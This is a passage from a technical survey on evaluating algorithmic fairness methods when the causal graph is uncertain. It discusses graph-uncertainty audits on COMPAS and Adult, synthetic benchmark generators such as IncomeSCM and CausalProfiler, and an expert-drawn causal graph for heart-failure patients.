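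An equalized-odds method therefore makes the same correction in both scenarios. The correction stops the lender from using group membership in the profiling scenario, but makes the lender start using it in the wealth scenario, where two people with equal wealth then receive scores two points apart. Some people would welcome this as a remedy for unequal wealth, and others would call it discrimination.

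A causal criterion can distinguish the scenarios. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of unresolved discrimination, which is present when the sensitive attribute influences a prediction through a path that no acceptable variable blocks. If wealth is acceptable, the most accurate score has unresolved discrimination in the profiling scenario but not in the wealth scenario. Applying the criterion, however, requires a causal graph and a judgement about whether wealth is acceptable.

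Criscuolo and colleagues propose combining both kinds of measure and offer a decision tree for choosing among them. Its questions include whether the user wants to modify the predictions and whether to analyse groups or individuals. They acknowledge that several graphs can fit the same data equally well, but none of the questions they describe is about whether the user has an agreed graph. A user could follow the tree to the total effect and still not know whether model 1 or model 2 is fairer.

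### Is a rough graph enough?

A more promising reply is that evaluators rarely need to know every arrow in the causal graph. The standard fairness model only requires analysts to sort variables into confounders and mediators, so two analysts who disagree only about the arrows among mediators can still rank methods by total effect.

The lender's two analysts disagree about how to sort C, and a coarser graph does not help them because even the coarsest useful graph has to place C on one side or the other. Methods that remove an effect through some mediators and keep it through others also need a more detailed graph.

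Clusters have a similar limit. For Adult, Chikahara combined marital status with relationship, which sensibly avoids drawing a causal arrow between two columns that overlap by definition. He also combined education with native country, and treated race as a sensitive attribute alongside sex. Race may influence education, and country of birth may influence race if people's racial identity depends on where they grew up. In that case, race and the cluster containing education and native country would influence each other. C-IFair's guarantees assume that there are no such loops and that no hidden variable influences two of the columns. Ancestry would violate the second assumption.

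Chikahara reports that the method could still improve fairness in tests where the clusters broke the rule about loops. For race in Adult, an analyst could avoid this loop by putting education and native country in separate clusters, but would then have to decide how native country and race are related. If the analyst studied only sex, the original cluster would not create the loop, because neither education nor native country influences a person's sex.

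## Repeat the comparison over a set of plausible graphs

The lender's two analysts agree on every record but rank models 1 and 2 differently. An evaluator who cannot tell which analyst's graph is correct can score the models on both graphs, and on any other plausible graph, and report how the result varies. Valério and colleagues developed such a procedure, called counterfactual fairness with graph uncertainty (CF-GU), for auditing one model at a time.

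### How CF-GU works

CF-GU first draws many random samples of rows from the training data, with replacement, each as large as the original dataset. Some people appear more than once in a sample and others not at all, so weak associations show up in some samples but not others.

On each sample, CF-GU runs a discovery algorithm under the analyst's constraints, such as "nothing influences sex". Valério and colleagues used BOSS (best order score search), which tries different orderings of the variables and keeps the one whose graph scores best. The output is an equivalence class, and CF-GU adds every graph in it to a common pool.

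The next step measures how much the graphs in the pool disagree. For each arrow e that appears in at least one graph, p_e is the share of graphs that contain it. The entropy of the arrow is

H_e = −p_e ln p_e − (1 − p_e) ln(1 − p_e)

and the entropy of the pool is the average over the set E of all such arrows, scaled so that the maximum is 1:

H = Σ_e H_e / (|E| ln 2)

An arrow adds the most when half of the graphs contain it, and almost nothing when nearly all or nearly none of them do.

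Suppose the pool consists of the three graphs in the equivalence class of sex → occupation → income. One graph has an arrow from sex to occupation, and the other two have the reverse. Two graphs have an arrow from occupation to income, and the other has the reverse. Each arrow has a share of 1/3 or 2/3, and the entropy of the pool is 0.92. If we require that nothing influences sex, only sex → occupation → income remains and the entropy is zero. The shares are counts of graphs, not probabilities that an arrow is correct, because the data support all three graphs equally well.

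CF-GU then fits a structural causal model to each graph, using the sample that produced the graph. It uses each model to calculate a counterfactual version of every person in the test set, as in the example of Bob and the tax authority, and runs the classifier on that version. This gives two switch rates for each graph: the share of negative predictions that become positive when the sensitive attribute changes, and the share of positive predictions that become negative. The audit reports the mean of each rate and an interval that covers 95% of the graphs.

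### COMPAS and Adult

For COMPAS, Valério and colleagues trained three classifiers on 4,920 Black and white defendants, without the race column, and tested them on another 1,230. They drew 100 samples. Without constraints, the pool had 1,061 graphs. They then added a time order that put race, age and sex before the criminal record and current charge, and forbade any arrow among race, age and sex. Together, these constraints left 352 graphs. The table gives the share of predictions that switch when race changes, with the 95% interval across these graphs.

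| | White defendants predicted not to reoffend | Black defendants predicted to reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 26.5% (24.5 to 29.1) | 39.1% (37.4 to 41.7) |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% (28.8 to 28.8) | 28.2% (28.2 to 28.2) |
| Random forest | 42.2% (41.7 to 42.3) | 37.2% (36.7 to 37.3) |

All three classifiers fail counterfactual fairness by a wide margin, and the choice among the 352 graphs hardly changes the results. The intervals for gradient boosting have zero width. This classifier combines decision trees, whose predictions change in steps, so slightly different estimates of how race affects prior convictions can all move the same people across a threshold. A narrow interval can therefore reflect the kind of classifier as well as agreement among the graphs.

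The constraints also removed the arrow between race and age. Binkytė and colleagues had found that the direction of this arrow changed the sign of indirect discrimination. An analyst who thinks that police arrest Black people at younger ages will find no graph in the pool that represents this view.

For Adult, Valério and colleagues drew only ten samples and audited classifiers trained without the column for sex. When they set no constraints, they read the results as pointing to no discrimination, with high uncertainty. Those results are better described as inconclusive, because the mean share of men who would lose a high-income prediction if they were women was already high for two of the three classifiers. When they added a time order that put sex, race, age and native country first, that share rose, its interval narrowed, and they found unfairness against women with high confidence.

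The time order probably had this effect by removing graphs with arrows into sex. If a classifier doesn't take sex as an input, changing a person's sex can affect its prediction only by changing other columns. In a graph where marital status influences sex, changing a person's sex doesn't change their marital status, so the classifier receives nearly the same data as before.

On Adult, entropy rose from 0.50 to 0.67 when the time order was added, although the verdict became more certain. Valério and colleagues explain that the constraints ruled out unrealistic arrows that the algorithm had drawn consistently, leaving plausible ones that varied more across samples. Many of those differences, such as the direction of an arrow between education and occupation, need not affect the verdict. An evaluator should therefore judge the audit by the range of switch rates and use entropy to find where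 the graphs differ.

A test on 1,000 artificial records, with a sensitive attribute A and two features, X₁ and X₂, shows how much the result can depend on the constraints. Under the constraint that A comes first, logistic regression switched 58% of negative predictions (interval 50% to 67%). Under only the constraint that A has no direct influence on X₁, it switched 0.4% (interval 0 to 7%). The intervals do not overlap even though the records were the same, so at least one of these estimates is wrong.

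Samples also contribute unequally to the pool. If nine samples each produce one graph and the tenth produces a class of 91 graphs, the tenth supplies 91% of the pool. Giving each sample the same total weight would fix this. CF-GU uses a single discovery algorithm, although Zanna and colleagues got three different graphs of Adult from PC, GES and FCI. An evaluator could run several algorithms and add the graphs that other researchers have drawn.

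### Methods that do not commit to one graph

Some researchers use several graphs to train a model instead of to audit one. Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, add a penalty for each causal model that someone considers plausible. Their method minimizes

average prediction loss + λ Σ_j (average unfairness under causal model j)

A person's unfairness under model j is max(0, |f(x, a) − f(x_j′, a′)| − ε), where f is the predictor and x_j′ is what the person's other attributes x would have been under model j if their sensitive attribute had been a′ instead of a. Changes smaller than ε count as zero. The tolerance is needed because each added causal model rules out more predictors, and in the limit only a constant prediction is fair under all of them.

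In the lender's data, tolerating a small total effect allows a more accurate predictor. A constant score of 0.45 has no total effect under either graph, but its mean squared error is 0.2475. If the total effect may be as large as 0.1 in either direction, the most accurate predictor is 0.333 + 0.333C − 0.1A. Its total effect is 0.10 if C is a mediator and −0.10 if C is a confounder. Its mean squared error is 0.199, compared with 0.185 for model 1.

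Russell and colleagues tested their method on law students and on COMPAS, with two causal models for each. The method reduced unfairness under both models and still predicted better than a constant. The two law school models were ones Kusner and colleagues had already fitted, with and without the "knowledge" variable. Both COMPAS models treat race and age as having no causes. But neither test included a dispute like the lender's, in which one analyst treats a variable as a mediator and the other treats it as a confounder.

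Another approach uses only what all graphs in an equivalence class have in common. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) sort variables by whether the sensitive attribute influences them in every graph (definite descendants), in none (definite non-descendants) or in only some (possible descendants). A predictor that uses only definite non-descendants is counterfactually fair whichever graph in the class is correct. On artificial data with ten variables, this predictor had an average error of 1.14, compared with 0.62 for a model that used all the variables. Adding the possible descendants lowered the error to 1.03 and raised average unfairness from zero to 0.023, compared with 0.288 for the full model.

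Zuo and colleagues also proved that if nothing influences the sensitive attribute, no variable is left as only a possible descendant, so the safe variables are the same in every remaining graph. Sex seems to meet this condition, but in Adult, discovery algorithms left the edge between sex and age undirected, and assuming that nothing influences sex would direct it from sex to age. Age would then count as an effect of sex, although the association more likely comes from who had paid work. The method assumes no such selection or hidden confounders.

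Kusner and colleagues suggest treating the causes of a sensitive attribute as sensitive too. If place of origin influences religion, for example, both would be sensitive attributes. The lender's analysts could treat living in the capital the same way. They would then no longer need to agree on the arrow, but the lender would lose the use of the only column that predicts repayment decisions in its records.

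Using only non-descendants of the sensitive attribute can leave a model with no columns to learn from. In *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2024), every other column in a dataset of 32,581 borrowers was a descendant of age. The method therefore keeps all the columns and penalizes the effect of the sensitive attribute on the prediction. With no legitimate mediators to hold fixed, the method can calculate this effect as long as no undirected line touches the sensitive attribute. Otherwise it lists the possible directions and penalizes the average unfairness across them.

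Models 1 and 2 both have an average unfairness of 0.15, so the average hides what the lender's analysts disagree about. Russell and colleagues reject a related proposal, averaging fair predictors over causal models, because the averaged predictor may be clearly unfair under one or all of those causal models and because a regulator may want to limit the worst case. Chikahara penalizes the worst case in C-IFair but evaluated it on Adult with a single borrowed graph.

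### Hidden causes and faulty records

All the graphs in a pool can lack the same variable. Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden cause, or how large an error in the data, would have to be to change a result. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) applies this to direct, indirect and spurious effects. The analyst sets limits on how strongly hidden causes can disturb the mediators and the outcome, and the method calculates the smallest and largest effects compatible with those limits. The true effect lies between these two values if the limits are loose enough, but the analyst cannot tell from the dataset how loose they need to be.

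A chapter of *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) does something similar for counterfactual fairness. It keeps the graph fixed but lets the noise terms of different variables be correlated, as they would be if the variables shared a hidden cause. It then finds the largest resulting difference between two predictors that were each supposed to be fair.

Observational measures are also sensitive to faults in the data. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) calculate bounds on these measures under three such faults: labels that record something other than the intended outcome, people missing from the data, and policies that affect the outcome, such as the interest rate a bank sets. They tested a classifier trained to satisfy equalized odds on the Adult dataset. When they allowed for up to 5% of labels being wrong and up to 5% of people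 being missing, the upper bound on the classifier's violation of equalized odds reached the highest possible value.

This is a worst case, but so few errors could matter because Adult contains few high-income women. Women make up about a third of the records and about 11% of women have high incomes, so high-income women are less than 4% of the records. If 5% of all labels could be wrong, all of these women's labels could be wrong. Across 14 datasets, Fawkes and colleagues found that demographic parity was the most robust measure. This is expected because it does not use the recorded outcomes.

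The bounds depend on further assumptions. Suppose every new offence recorded in COMPAS happened, but some offences went unrecorded. If the chance of going unrecorded is the same for all reoffenders in a racial group, the recorded reoffenders are a representative sample and the measured false negative rate is correct, however many offences are missing. If that chance also depends on where a defendant lives, for example, the data give only bounds on the rate. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, then adding more to see which ones produce the result.

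### Datasets from neighbouring graphs

Besides the effect of leaving out features, Monjezi and colleagues tested methods for reducing unfairness. They fitted 1,000 slightly different sets of equations to each graph in an equivalence class and generated a dataset from each set. They discarded records that were too far from the real data, then searched for pairs of datasets on which the same method had different effects.

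The equalized-odds method of Hardt and colleagues gave consistent results in five of 15 combinations of dataset and training algorithm. A related method, calibrated equalized odds, did so in two. With logistic regression on versions of Adult, the first method widened the gap in true positive rates by 0.27 on one generated dataset and narrowed it by 0.10 on another. With decision trees, it changed the gap by at most 0.01.

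An observational method does not use a graph, so these results are about the data it may encounter. They do not show that arrow directions caused the differences, because some of the contradictory pairs in the experiments on leaving out features came from the same graph with different equations. The search was also designed to find extreme pairs. Still, a method's advantage on the one published version of Adult may disappear after small changes in the relations among the dataset's columns.

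### Score both methods on every graph

Valério and colleagues reported a separate range for each classifier, and none of the classifiers was a fairness method. Comparing an observational fairness method with a causal one requires an extension of their audit, which could work as follows:

1. Choose the test records, the sensitive attribute and the causal measure, and publish the list of graphs before calculating any scores.
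2. For each graph g, fit one set of equations and use it to calculate the unfairness U_g of both models.
3. Take the difference, D_g = U_g(model 1) − U_g(model 2). A negative value means that model 1 is fairer on that graph.
4. Report the smallest and largest D_g, and name the graphs on which the order changes.

The differences between two models on each graph contain information that their separate ranges don't. Suppose another lender copies model 1 but adds 0.05 to the score of everyone in religious group 1. The size of the total effect is 0.30 or zero for model 1, depending on the graph, and 0.35 or 0.05 for the copy. The two ranges overlap almost completely, yet model 1 is fairer by 0.05 on both graphs. Models 1 and 2 have identical ranges, from zero to 0.30, but D_g is 0.30 on one graph and −0.30 on the other, so which model is fairer depends on the graph.

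The COMPAS audit contains a real example. Among white defendants predicted not to reoffend, the switch rate for logistic regression ranged from 24.5% to 29.1% across the graphs, while the rate for gradient boosting stayed at 28.8%. Logistic regression was therefore fairer by up to 4.3 points on some graphs and less fair by a negligible 0.3 points at most on others. Among Black defendants predicted to reoffend, it was less fair by at least 9 points. The ranking here depends much more on which defendants' predictions one examines than on the graph.

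A causal method will score well on the graph it was given, so the evaluator should train it on each graph and score every model on all of them. In the lender's example, the causal method produces model 2 when given the mediator graph and model 1 when given the confounder graph. Model 2 is also the most accurate predictor with a zero parity gap, so it can represent the observational method. The table shows the causal method's unfairness minus the observational method's.

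| Causal method trained with C as | Scored with C as a mediator | Scored with C as a confounder |
|---|---|---|
| A mediator | 0 | 0 |
| A confounder | 0.30 | −0.30 |

The causal method is fairer only when the confounder graph is used for both training and scoring. Evaluating with that graph alone would have made the causal method look clearly fairer.

The evaluator needs to estimate sampling error separately. One way is to repeat the calculation on resampled data, using the same rows for both methods, and report an interval for D_g on each graph. More records might settle the methods' order if it changes between samples on a single graph, but they will not if it changes between graphs in the same equivalence class.

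### Who chooses the graphs

Adding graphs can widen the range of D_g but never narrow it, so someone could produce a clear winner by leaving out an inconvenient graph, or discredit a comparison by adding an absurd one. Percentages are even easier to manipulate. If nine graphs treat C as a mediator and differ only in details, and one treats it as a confounder, model 2 is fairer on 90% of them, but only because the list includes nine versions of the same assumption. People who disagree about the dataset should each be able to add graphs, with reasons, and the evaluator should publish D_g for every graph so that readers can drop those they reject. For Adult, the list should include at least the graphs of Nabi and Shpitser and of Johansson.

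Under Nabi and Shpitser's graph, hidden common causes prevent the evaluator from calculating the direct effect of sex on recorded income. If the evaluator skips every graph on which a measure is unavailable and doesn't report this, only graphs without such hidden causes remain, and their agreement will look more convincing than it should. The evaluator should list the skipped graphs and, where possible, replace the missing values with bounds from a sensitivity analysis.

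All the graphs can share the same error if they ignore how people were selected into the dataset. Fawkes and colleagues point out that the sensitive attribute nearly always influences who appears in a fairness dataset, and that ordinary causal graphs then cannot represent most of these datasets correctly. For example, Adult includes only people with paid work, so three hundred graphs that all ignore this restriction are not independent checks.

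Sometimes the range is too wide to rank the methods, as it is for models 1 and 2. The evaluator can still report which arrow the ranking depends on, and whether another measure, such as the direct effect, gives the same order on every graph. Someone who must still choose a model could prefer the one with the smallest worst-case effect. That rule would favour the compromise predictor over models 1 and 2, because its total effect is never larger than 0.10. But the rule treats the two analysts' graphs equally, and an analyst who is nearly sure that religion influences where people live has little reason to accept that.

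## Test on data generated from a known graph

Evaluators who generate their own data know the causal graph behind it. They write a structural causal model, draw random noise for each person and compute the variables in causal order. Because they know each person's noise, they can check even counterfactual fairness against the true counterfactuals. With real records, they have to estimate the counterfactuals from a fitted model. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) fits such a model to the law school data, which required assuming that nothing influences race or gender.

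Two different generators can produce the hypothetical lender's records, where A is religion, C is living in the capital and Y is approval:

| | C is a mediator | C is a confounder |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A = 1 with probability 0.5 | C = 1 with probability 0.5 |
| Second step | C = 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.6A | A = 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.6C |
| Third step | Y = 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.5C | Y = 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.5C |
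| True total effect of religion | 0.30 | 0 |

Both generators match the lender's records perfectly, but their total effects describe the generators, not the lender. If a method estimates the total effect from the records alone, its errors on the two generators must add up to at least 0.30.

Data are synthetic if researchers invented all the equations, and semi-synthetic if they fitted some of the equations to a real dataset.

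### A simulator based on Adult

Johansson's IncomeSCM is a semi-synthetic simulator that uses the graph reversing Nabi and Shpitser's arrow between marital status and education. Johansson used the 30,162 complete records to fit an equation that predicts each variable from its direct causes. Education, for example, depends on age, race, sex and native country, plus noise. Adult records only whether an income is above $50,000, so he trained a model to predict that and rescaled its predictions into dollar incomes that average about $70,000.

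He also invented a column recording whether a person studies full time, takes a day or evening course, or does not study in a given year. Adult describes people at one moment, so he wrote rules by hand for how they change from one year to the next. Under these rules, everyone gets a year older, most people keep their occupation, raises depend on earlier studies, and full-time students earn nothing that year.

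The benchmark contains 50,000 simulated people, and the task is to estimate how full-time study in year 2, compared with no study, changes income in year 7. To get the true effect, Johansson simulated another group twice, once with everyone studying full time in year 2 and once with no one studying. The average difference in year 7 income was $40,919, which seems far too large for the real world, even if many of the simulated students continue studying after year 2.

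Johansson compared several ways of estimating this effect from the 50,000 records. One fits separate income models for people who studied and people who did not, then subtracts their predictions. Another fits a single model with study as an input. A third gives more weight to people who made an unlikely choice, so that the two groups become comparable. He ran each with all the variables recorded before the choice, and again with only the direct causes of studying. In theory, adjusting for either set is enough to remove confounding.

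| Estimator | Error with all variables | Error with direct causes only |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, boosted trees | $207 | $16,549 |
| Two models, random forests | $2,719 | $10,931 |
| One model, random forest | $487 | $1,143 |
| Weighting, logistic regression | $18,645 | $12,106 |
| Weighting, random forest | $57,025 | $58,118 |

The last estimator's error is larger than the effect itself, although its model predicted very well who would study. Accurate prediction can harm this kind of estimator because few people who studied then resemble people who did not. An evaluator could have the same problem with sex in Adult, where the values "husband" and "wife" nearly always reveal it.

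Methods that predicted income well did not always estimate the effect of studying well either. With all the variables, the two random-forest methods that model income predicted it equally well, but the version with two models explained 30% of the variation between people in the effect of studying, while the version with one model explained 3%. Fairness evaluators should therefore test their estimator as well as their graph, since errors this large can occur even when the graph is correct.

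### What a fairness version would need

Johansson wanted an intervention that an experimenter could carry out, so he ruled out sex and race as the main intervention. The software could still simulate a change of sex, because the graph has arrows from sex to several variables, including education, occupation, hours and income. A fairness benchmark would also need a yes-or-no outcome for models to predict, a second version of each person with a different sex and the same noise, and a list of the paths that count as unfair. Its designer would have to measure the direct effect of sex in the fitted equations, and ideally would let users change that effect.

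A similar test exists for methods that make a series of decisions about each person. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted a generator to a real dataset called PowerED and simulated counterfactual histories for 10,000 people. Its method was the most counterfactually fair of the non-random methods for every sensitive attribute except ethnicity. The paper also measured the quality of the decisions, which matters because choosing at random is perfectly fair.

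A fairness version of IncomeSCM would also need a confounder to make causal and observational methods differ on the total effect. Sex has no causes in Johansson's graph, so its total effect equals the parity gap, and no causal method could do better on that effect than an observational method that removes the gap. The two kinds of method could still differ on direct and indirect effects. The designer could add a confounder by using race as the sensitive attribute and making ancestry a hidden cause of both race and native country.

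Counterfactual fairness would also depend on a programming choice. IncomeSCM chooses a category, such as an occupation, by adding random noise to each category's score and taking the category with the highest total. Other equations would fit the Adult dataset equally well but give different counterfactual occupations.

The simulator also starts from people who already have paid work. A designer could simulate the whole population and then apply Becker's rules for choosing records, but Adult has no data on the people those rules excluded. The designer would have to find data on them elsewhere or invent the equations that describe them.

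### Discrimination inserted on purpose

In *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, Zanna and Sano tested whether discovery methods could recover a known graph from generated samples of 15,000 and 50,000 records. They connected Adult's 15 variables with 28 arrows, deliberately including the direct arrows from sex and race to income that PC and GES missed. Unlike Johansson, they invented the equations, such as the rules that set hours based on sex and occupation.

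| Method | Arrows drawn | Share of these that are correct | Share of true arrows found | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 33 | 35% | 42% | 0.22 |
| GES | 44 | 37% | 58% | 6.29 |
| Language model, asked about each pair | 69 | 33% | 81% | 6.66 |
| Language model, asked variable by variable | 64 | 33% | 75% | 3.45 |
| Language model with statistical guidance | 17 | 79% | 46% | 0.77 |
| True graph | 28 | | | 4.89 |

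The total effect combines the effects of sex, race and age. It can exceed 1, so it is not a difference in probabilities. The total effect for GES is doubtful because its direct and indirect effects add up to only 2.89.

The last method is Zanna and Sano's own. It produced the most accurate graph and was the only one to find both direct arrows without adding a false one from age. But it found less than a sixth of the total effect, because it missed most of the indirect paths. An auditor who used its graph would greatly underestimate the unfairness in the generated data.

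The comparison also favoured this method. Zanna and Sano tried 200 settings of it on each dataset to find the ones whose graph best matched the true graph, which nobody could do with real data. They also tried several settings for two other methods, but they report no such search for PC or GES.

In the published equations for the noisy version of the data, a high income requires a person to be male and white, and to have enough capital gains, education and working hours. But other rules already give the occupation with large capital gains only to white men born in the US. Almost nobody else could reach the capital gains threshold, so deleting the direct arrows from sex and race to income would change the income of roughly one person in a thousand at most. Algorithms that rely on the data therefore had almost no chance of finding these arrows. A language model could guess them from the column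 names, and all three language-model methods did.

The reference graph also has arrows from 12 variables into income, but the published formula uses only five of them. One of the other seven is the survey weight, which the generator draws at random, so an algorithm that correctly leaves out the arrow from survey weight to income would lose points. If the program follows the published formula, a quarter of the arrows in the reference graph are wrong.

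### Many random models

*CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) presents software that generates many causal models instead of one. Users specify a range of models, such as those with 15 to 20 variables and linear equations. The software draws a random graph and random equations within that range, generates records from them, and picks a question, such as the average effect of one variable on another. It finds the true answer by simulating the intervention. Users can also supply their own graph and question.

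The team tested four methods that learn a structural causal model from data and a graph. For each range of variable counts, they generated 500 models and asked five questions about each. The table gives the mean squared error for models with 15 to 20 variables.

| Method | Linear equations | Small neural networks as equations |
|---|---|---|
| DCM | 0.153 | 0.028 |
| NCM | 0.462 | 0.011 |
| VACA | 0.421 | 0.009 |
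| CausalNF | 0.463 | 0.016 |

DCM was the most accurate with linear equations and the least accurate with neural networks. A benchmark with only one type of equation would not have shown this change in ranking. VACA failed to answer 53% of the questions about linear models, so its average for those models covers only the other 47% of questions.

The rankings of discovery algorithms also changed. With 10 to 20 variables and 1,000 records, a version of LiNGAM made the fewest errors in its arrows. With 30 to 50 variables and 50 records, PC made the fewest, but only because it drew so few arrows, and it found just 5% of the true ones. A graph with so few arrows would usually show no discrimination in a fairness audit.

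Hidden variables can increase error much more than different equations can. When the team hid 60% of the variables in linear models, CausalNF's mean error rose from 0.55 to 2.7 trillion, because a few models produced enormous errors. DCM's rose from 0.08 to 0.56. DeCaFlow, a method designed for hidden confounders, had an error of 0.34, but it received the full graph, including the hidden variables, information that few analysts of real data have.

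Hiding variables does not always create confounding. When 30% of the variables were hidden in random graphs of three to five variables, only 17% of the resulting models had a hidden common cause of two visible variables. A benchmark should therefore report both how many variables it hides and how often this creates confounding.

Panayiotou and colleagues did not test any fairness methods, and some of their choices would not suit a fairness benchmark. In one experiment on counterfactuals, they kept only questions whose true answer was not zero. Most random questions have an answer of zero, so a method that always gave answers near zero would otherwise have scored well. A fairness benchmark needs both kinds of question, because a method should also give the right answer when there is no discrimination. The software also cannot yet combine numerical and categorical variables in one model or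 simulate selection into a dataset, and Adult has both mixed variable types and selection.

Average results over many models also depend on how common each kind is. Suppose a benchmark uses the lender's two generators, and C is a confounder in a share p of the datasets. The observational method always produces model 2, which has a total effect of −0.30 when C is a confounder and zero otherwise, so its average unfairness is 0.30p. If the causal method receives the correct graph in a share q of the datasets of each kind, its average unfairness is 0.30(1 − q).

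Suppose a share p of the datasets have a confounder, and the causal method has the correct graph with probability q. The causal method is then fairer on average if q is greater than 1 − p. If a tenth of the datasets have a confounder, it needs the correct graph more than 90% of the time, but if half of them do, it needs it only more than half the time. The test's designer can therefore decide which method is fairer on average by choosing p. Using one realistic model does not avoid this choice, since it makes p either 0 or 1. Separate results for models with and without a confounder are more informative than the overall average.

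### The designer's advantage

Researchers often design the data on which they test their own method. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) uses generated outcomes that barely overlap between the two groups. According to the paper, this guarantees that methods enforcing demographic parity will be inaccurate. The data also include a useful feature that a rival causal method ignores. The sensitive attribute doesn't influence this feature, so the general method of Kusner and colleagues would allow a predictor to use it. These data illustrate a possible weakness of the rival methods but can't show how often it matters.

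A simulation can also give some algorithms an advantage by accident. In many simulations, each variable adds its own noise to the effects of its causes, so variables later in the causal order tend to vary more. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) showed that sorting variables by variance and then fitting regressions can recover the graph almost perfectly. Changing the units of real data would break this method, since measuring income in thousands of dollars rather than dollars divides its variance by a million. Evaluators can remove the difference by rescaling all variables to the same variance before running the algorithms.

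Robertson and colleagues trained their network on artificial causal models and tested it on artificial data. On 40% of 600 test datasets, no competing method was both fairer and more accurate. This is useful evidence about causal models similar to those used in training. A harder test would use a generator written by someone else, with features that the training models lacked, such as a cause of the sensitive attribute.

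Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this kind of bias is acceptable if it is visible. They ask researchers to publish the set of causal models, the questions, the training data, the program that generates them and how often it produces each kind of example. This would let readers see whether a benchmark favours one method, but it wouldn't make the benchmark representative of real data.

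### Does fitting real data help?

Semi-synthetic data can still have the worst of these problems, even though some of its equations come from real records. Poinsot and colleagues tested RealCause, a program that fits a generator to an existing dataset, on versions of IHDP. This benchmark combines real information about infants with invented outcomes, so the true effects are known. In the original test, RealCause's average effect was wrong by 0.17, when the true effect was 4.02. Over 100 versions of the dataset, the average error was 0.95 and the largest was 9.45. The ranking of methods also changed between runs.

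A generator's designer can calculate its effects exactly, but these results show that they may be far from the effects in the data it was meant to imitate. A generator fitted to Adult could have the same problem, and nobody could measure the error because the real effect of sex on income is unknown. Comparing simple statistics can reveal some faults. For example, IncomeSCM produces too many wives and gives about 40% of people incomes above $50,000, compared with 25% in the Adult records Johansson used. Part of the income difference is deliberate, because he matched more recent average earnings. But even a perfect match would not confirm that the generator has the right causes, as the lender's two generators show.

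Poinsot and colleagues acknowledge that a generator can include only what its designer thought of, but they consider synthetic tests necessary because no real dataset shows what would have happened to the same person under different conditions. They recommend starting with a simple model and adding one complication at a time, such as a hidden confounder or a biased sample. *FairSelect* (2026) did something similar for medical predictions by creating datasets that each isolate one source of bias, such as measurements shifted for one group. This makes it easier to see why a method fails, although real datasets usually have several problems at once.

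### Claims that generated data can support

Generated data are well suited to finding errors in software. For example, Mahajan's package gives two conflicting estimates for the law school data. Running it on generated students with a known effect of race could show which estimate is wrong. The generated students would not need to resemble real ones for this test.

A single generated dataset can also disprove a general claim. For example, the lender's confounder generator shows that removing the parity gap can create a total effect where there was none. Showing that a method usually works takes many datasets, and the conclusion applies only to the kinds of model tested. Such tests can support the claim that method X left a smaller direct effect than method Y in linear models without hidden confounders, but not the broader claim that method X is fairer.

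Evaluators can also measure how much a causal method depends on having the correct graph. They can give it the correct graph, then one with a reversed arrow, then one with a missing arrow, and score its predictions against the true model. An observational method trained on the same records provides a baseline. This would show how wrong the graph has to be before the causal method loses its advantage over the baseline, which evaluators cannot learn from Adult alone.

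For a comparison closer to Adult, an evaluator could fit one generator to Nabi and Shpitser's graph and another to Johansson's. The evaluator would know the values of the hidden common causes in Nabi and Shpitser's graph, so they could calculate the direct effect of sex, but they would have to invent the strength of those causes and should try several. If the causal method beat the observational one on both generators at every strength tested, the graphs' disagreement about the arrows would matter less for choosing between the methods. If the ranking changed, the evaluator would know which arrow or hidden cause to investigate, but would need evidence from outside Adult to settle it.

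## Publish a real dataset with a documented graph

The designer of a synthetic data generator can publish the true causal graph because they wrote it, but nobody can do that for Adult or any other dataset about real people. The publisher of a real dataset could still supply a proposed graph with a reason for each arrow. Researchers could then score their methods on the same graph and object to particular parts of it.

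### A graph for heart failure patients

*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, by the team that tested a language model on the Alzheimer's graph, does this for a dataset of 299 patients with heart failure. The columns include gender, age, smoking, several illnesses, blood tests, ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat), length of follow-up, and whether the patient died. Gender is the sensitive attribute and death is the outcome. The team drew the graph with one expert and cited medical research to support it.

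The graph links 27 of the 78 possible pairs of variables. The team ran four discovery algorithms on the records and compared the links each one found with the expert's, ignoring direction.

| | Expert's links found | Extra links | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 7 (26%) | 4 | 24 |
| FCI | 7 (26%) | 4 | 24 |
| GES | 6 (22%) | 1 | 22 |
| LiNGAM | 10 (37%) | 3 | 20 |

An empty graph would make 27 errors, only seven more than the best algorithm made. But these figures measure agreement with the expert, not accuracy. With 299 patients, a standard test misses a true correlation of 0.11 about half the time, so the algorithms probably missed some weak but real links. The expert may also have drawn links that don't exist among these patients.

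The team then calculated the effect of gender on death with the expert's graph and with FCI's. The direct effect changed from −6.88% to +3.17%, and the indirect effect from −4.48% to +5.03%. But with the expert's graph, both estimates had standard deviations above 39%, about four times the change in the direct effect. The experiment therefore shows neither that the choice of graph reverses the effect of gender nor that the choice is harmless, because the dataset is too small to reliably detect a difference of ten points.

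The roles of the variables are a clearer reason to prefer one graph. FCI's graph kept ejection fraction as a mediator but turned the other mediators into confounders. Blood sodium, for example, would then have to influence gender or share a cause with it, which is hard to defend and which an evaluator can reject without calculating anything.

### Written reasons expose mistakes

The expert's graph contains loops, which the team acknowledges and which standard causal graphs forbid. The medical reasons in the paper suggest how a loop can arise. Kidney disease causes anaemia, anaemia strains the heart, and a weak heart raises creatinine, a blood measure of kidney trouble. These effects can all occur over several months, but the dataset doesn't track the measurements over time.

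The standard fairness model hides such a loop by grouping all three variables as mediators. The problem remains, because earlier, unrecorded kidney damage could have affected both the ejection fraction and the chance of death.

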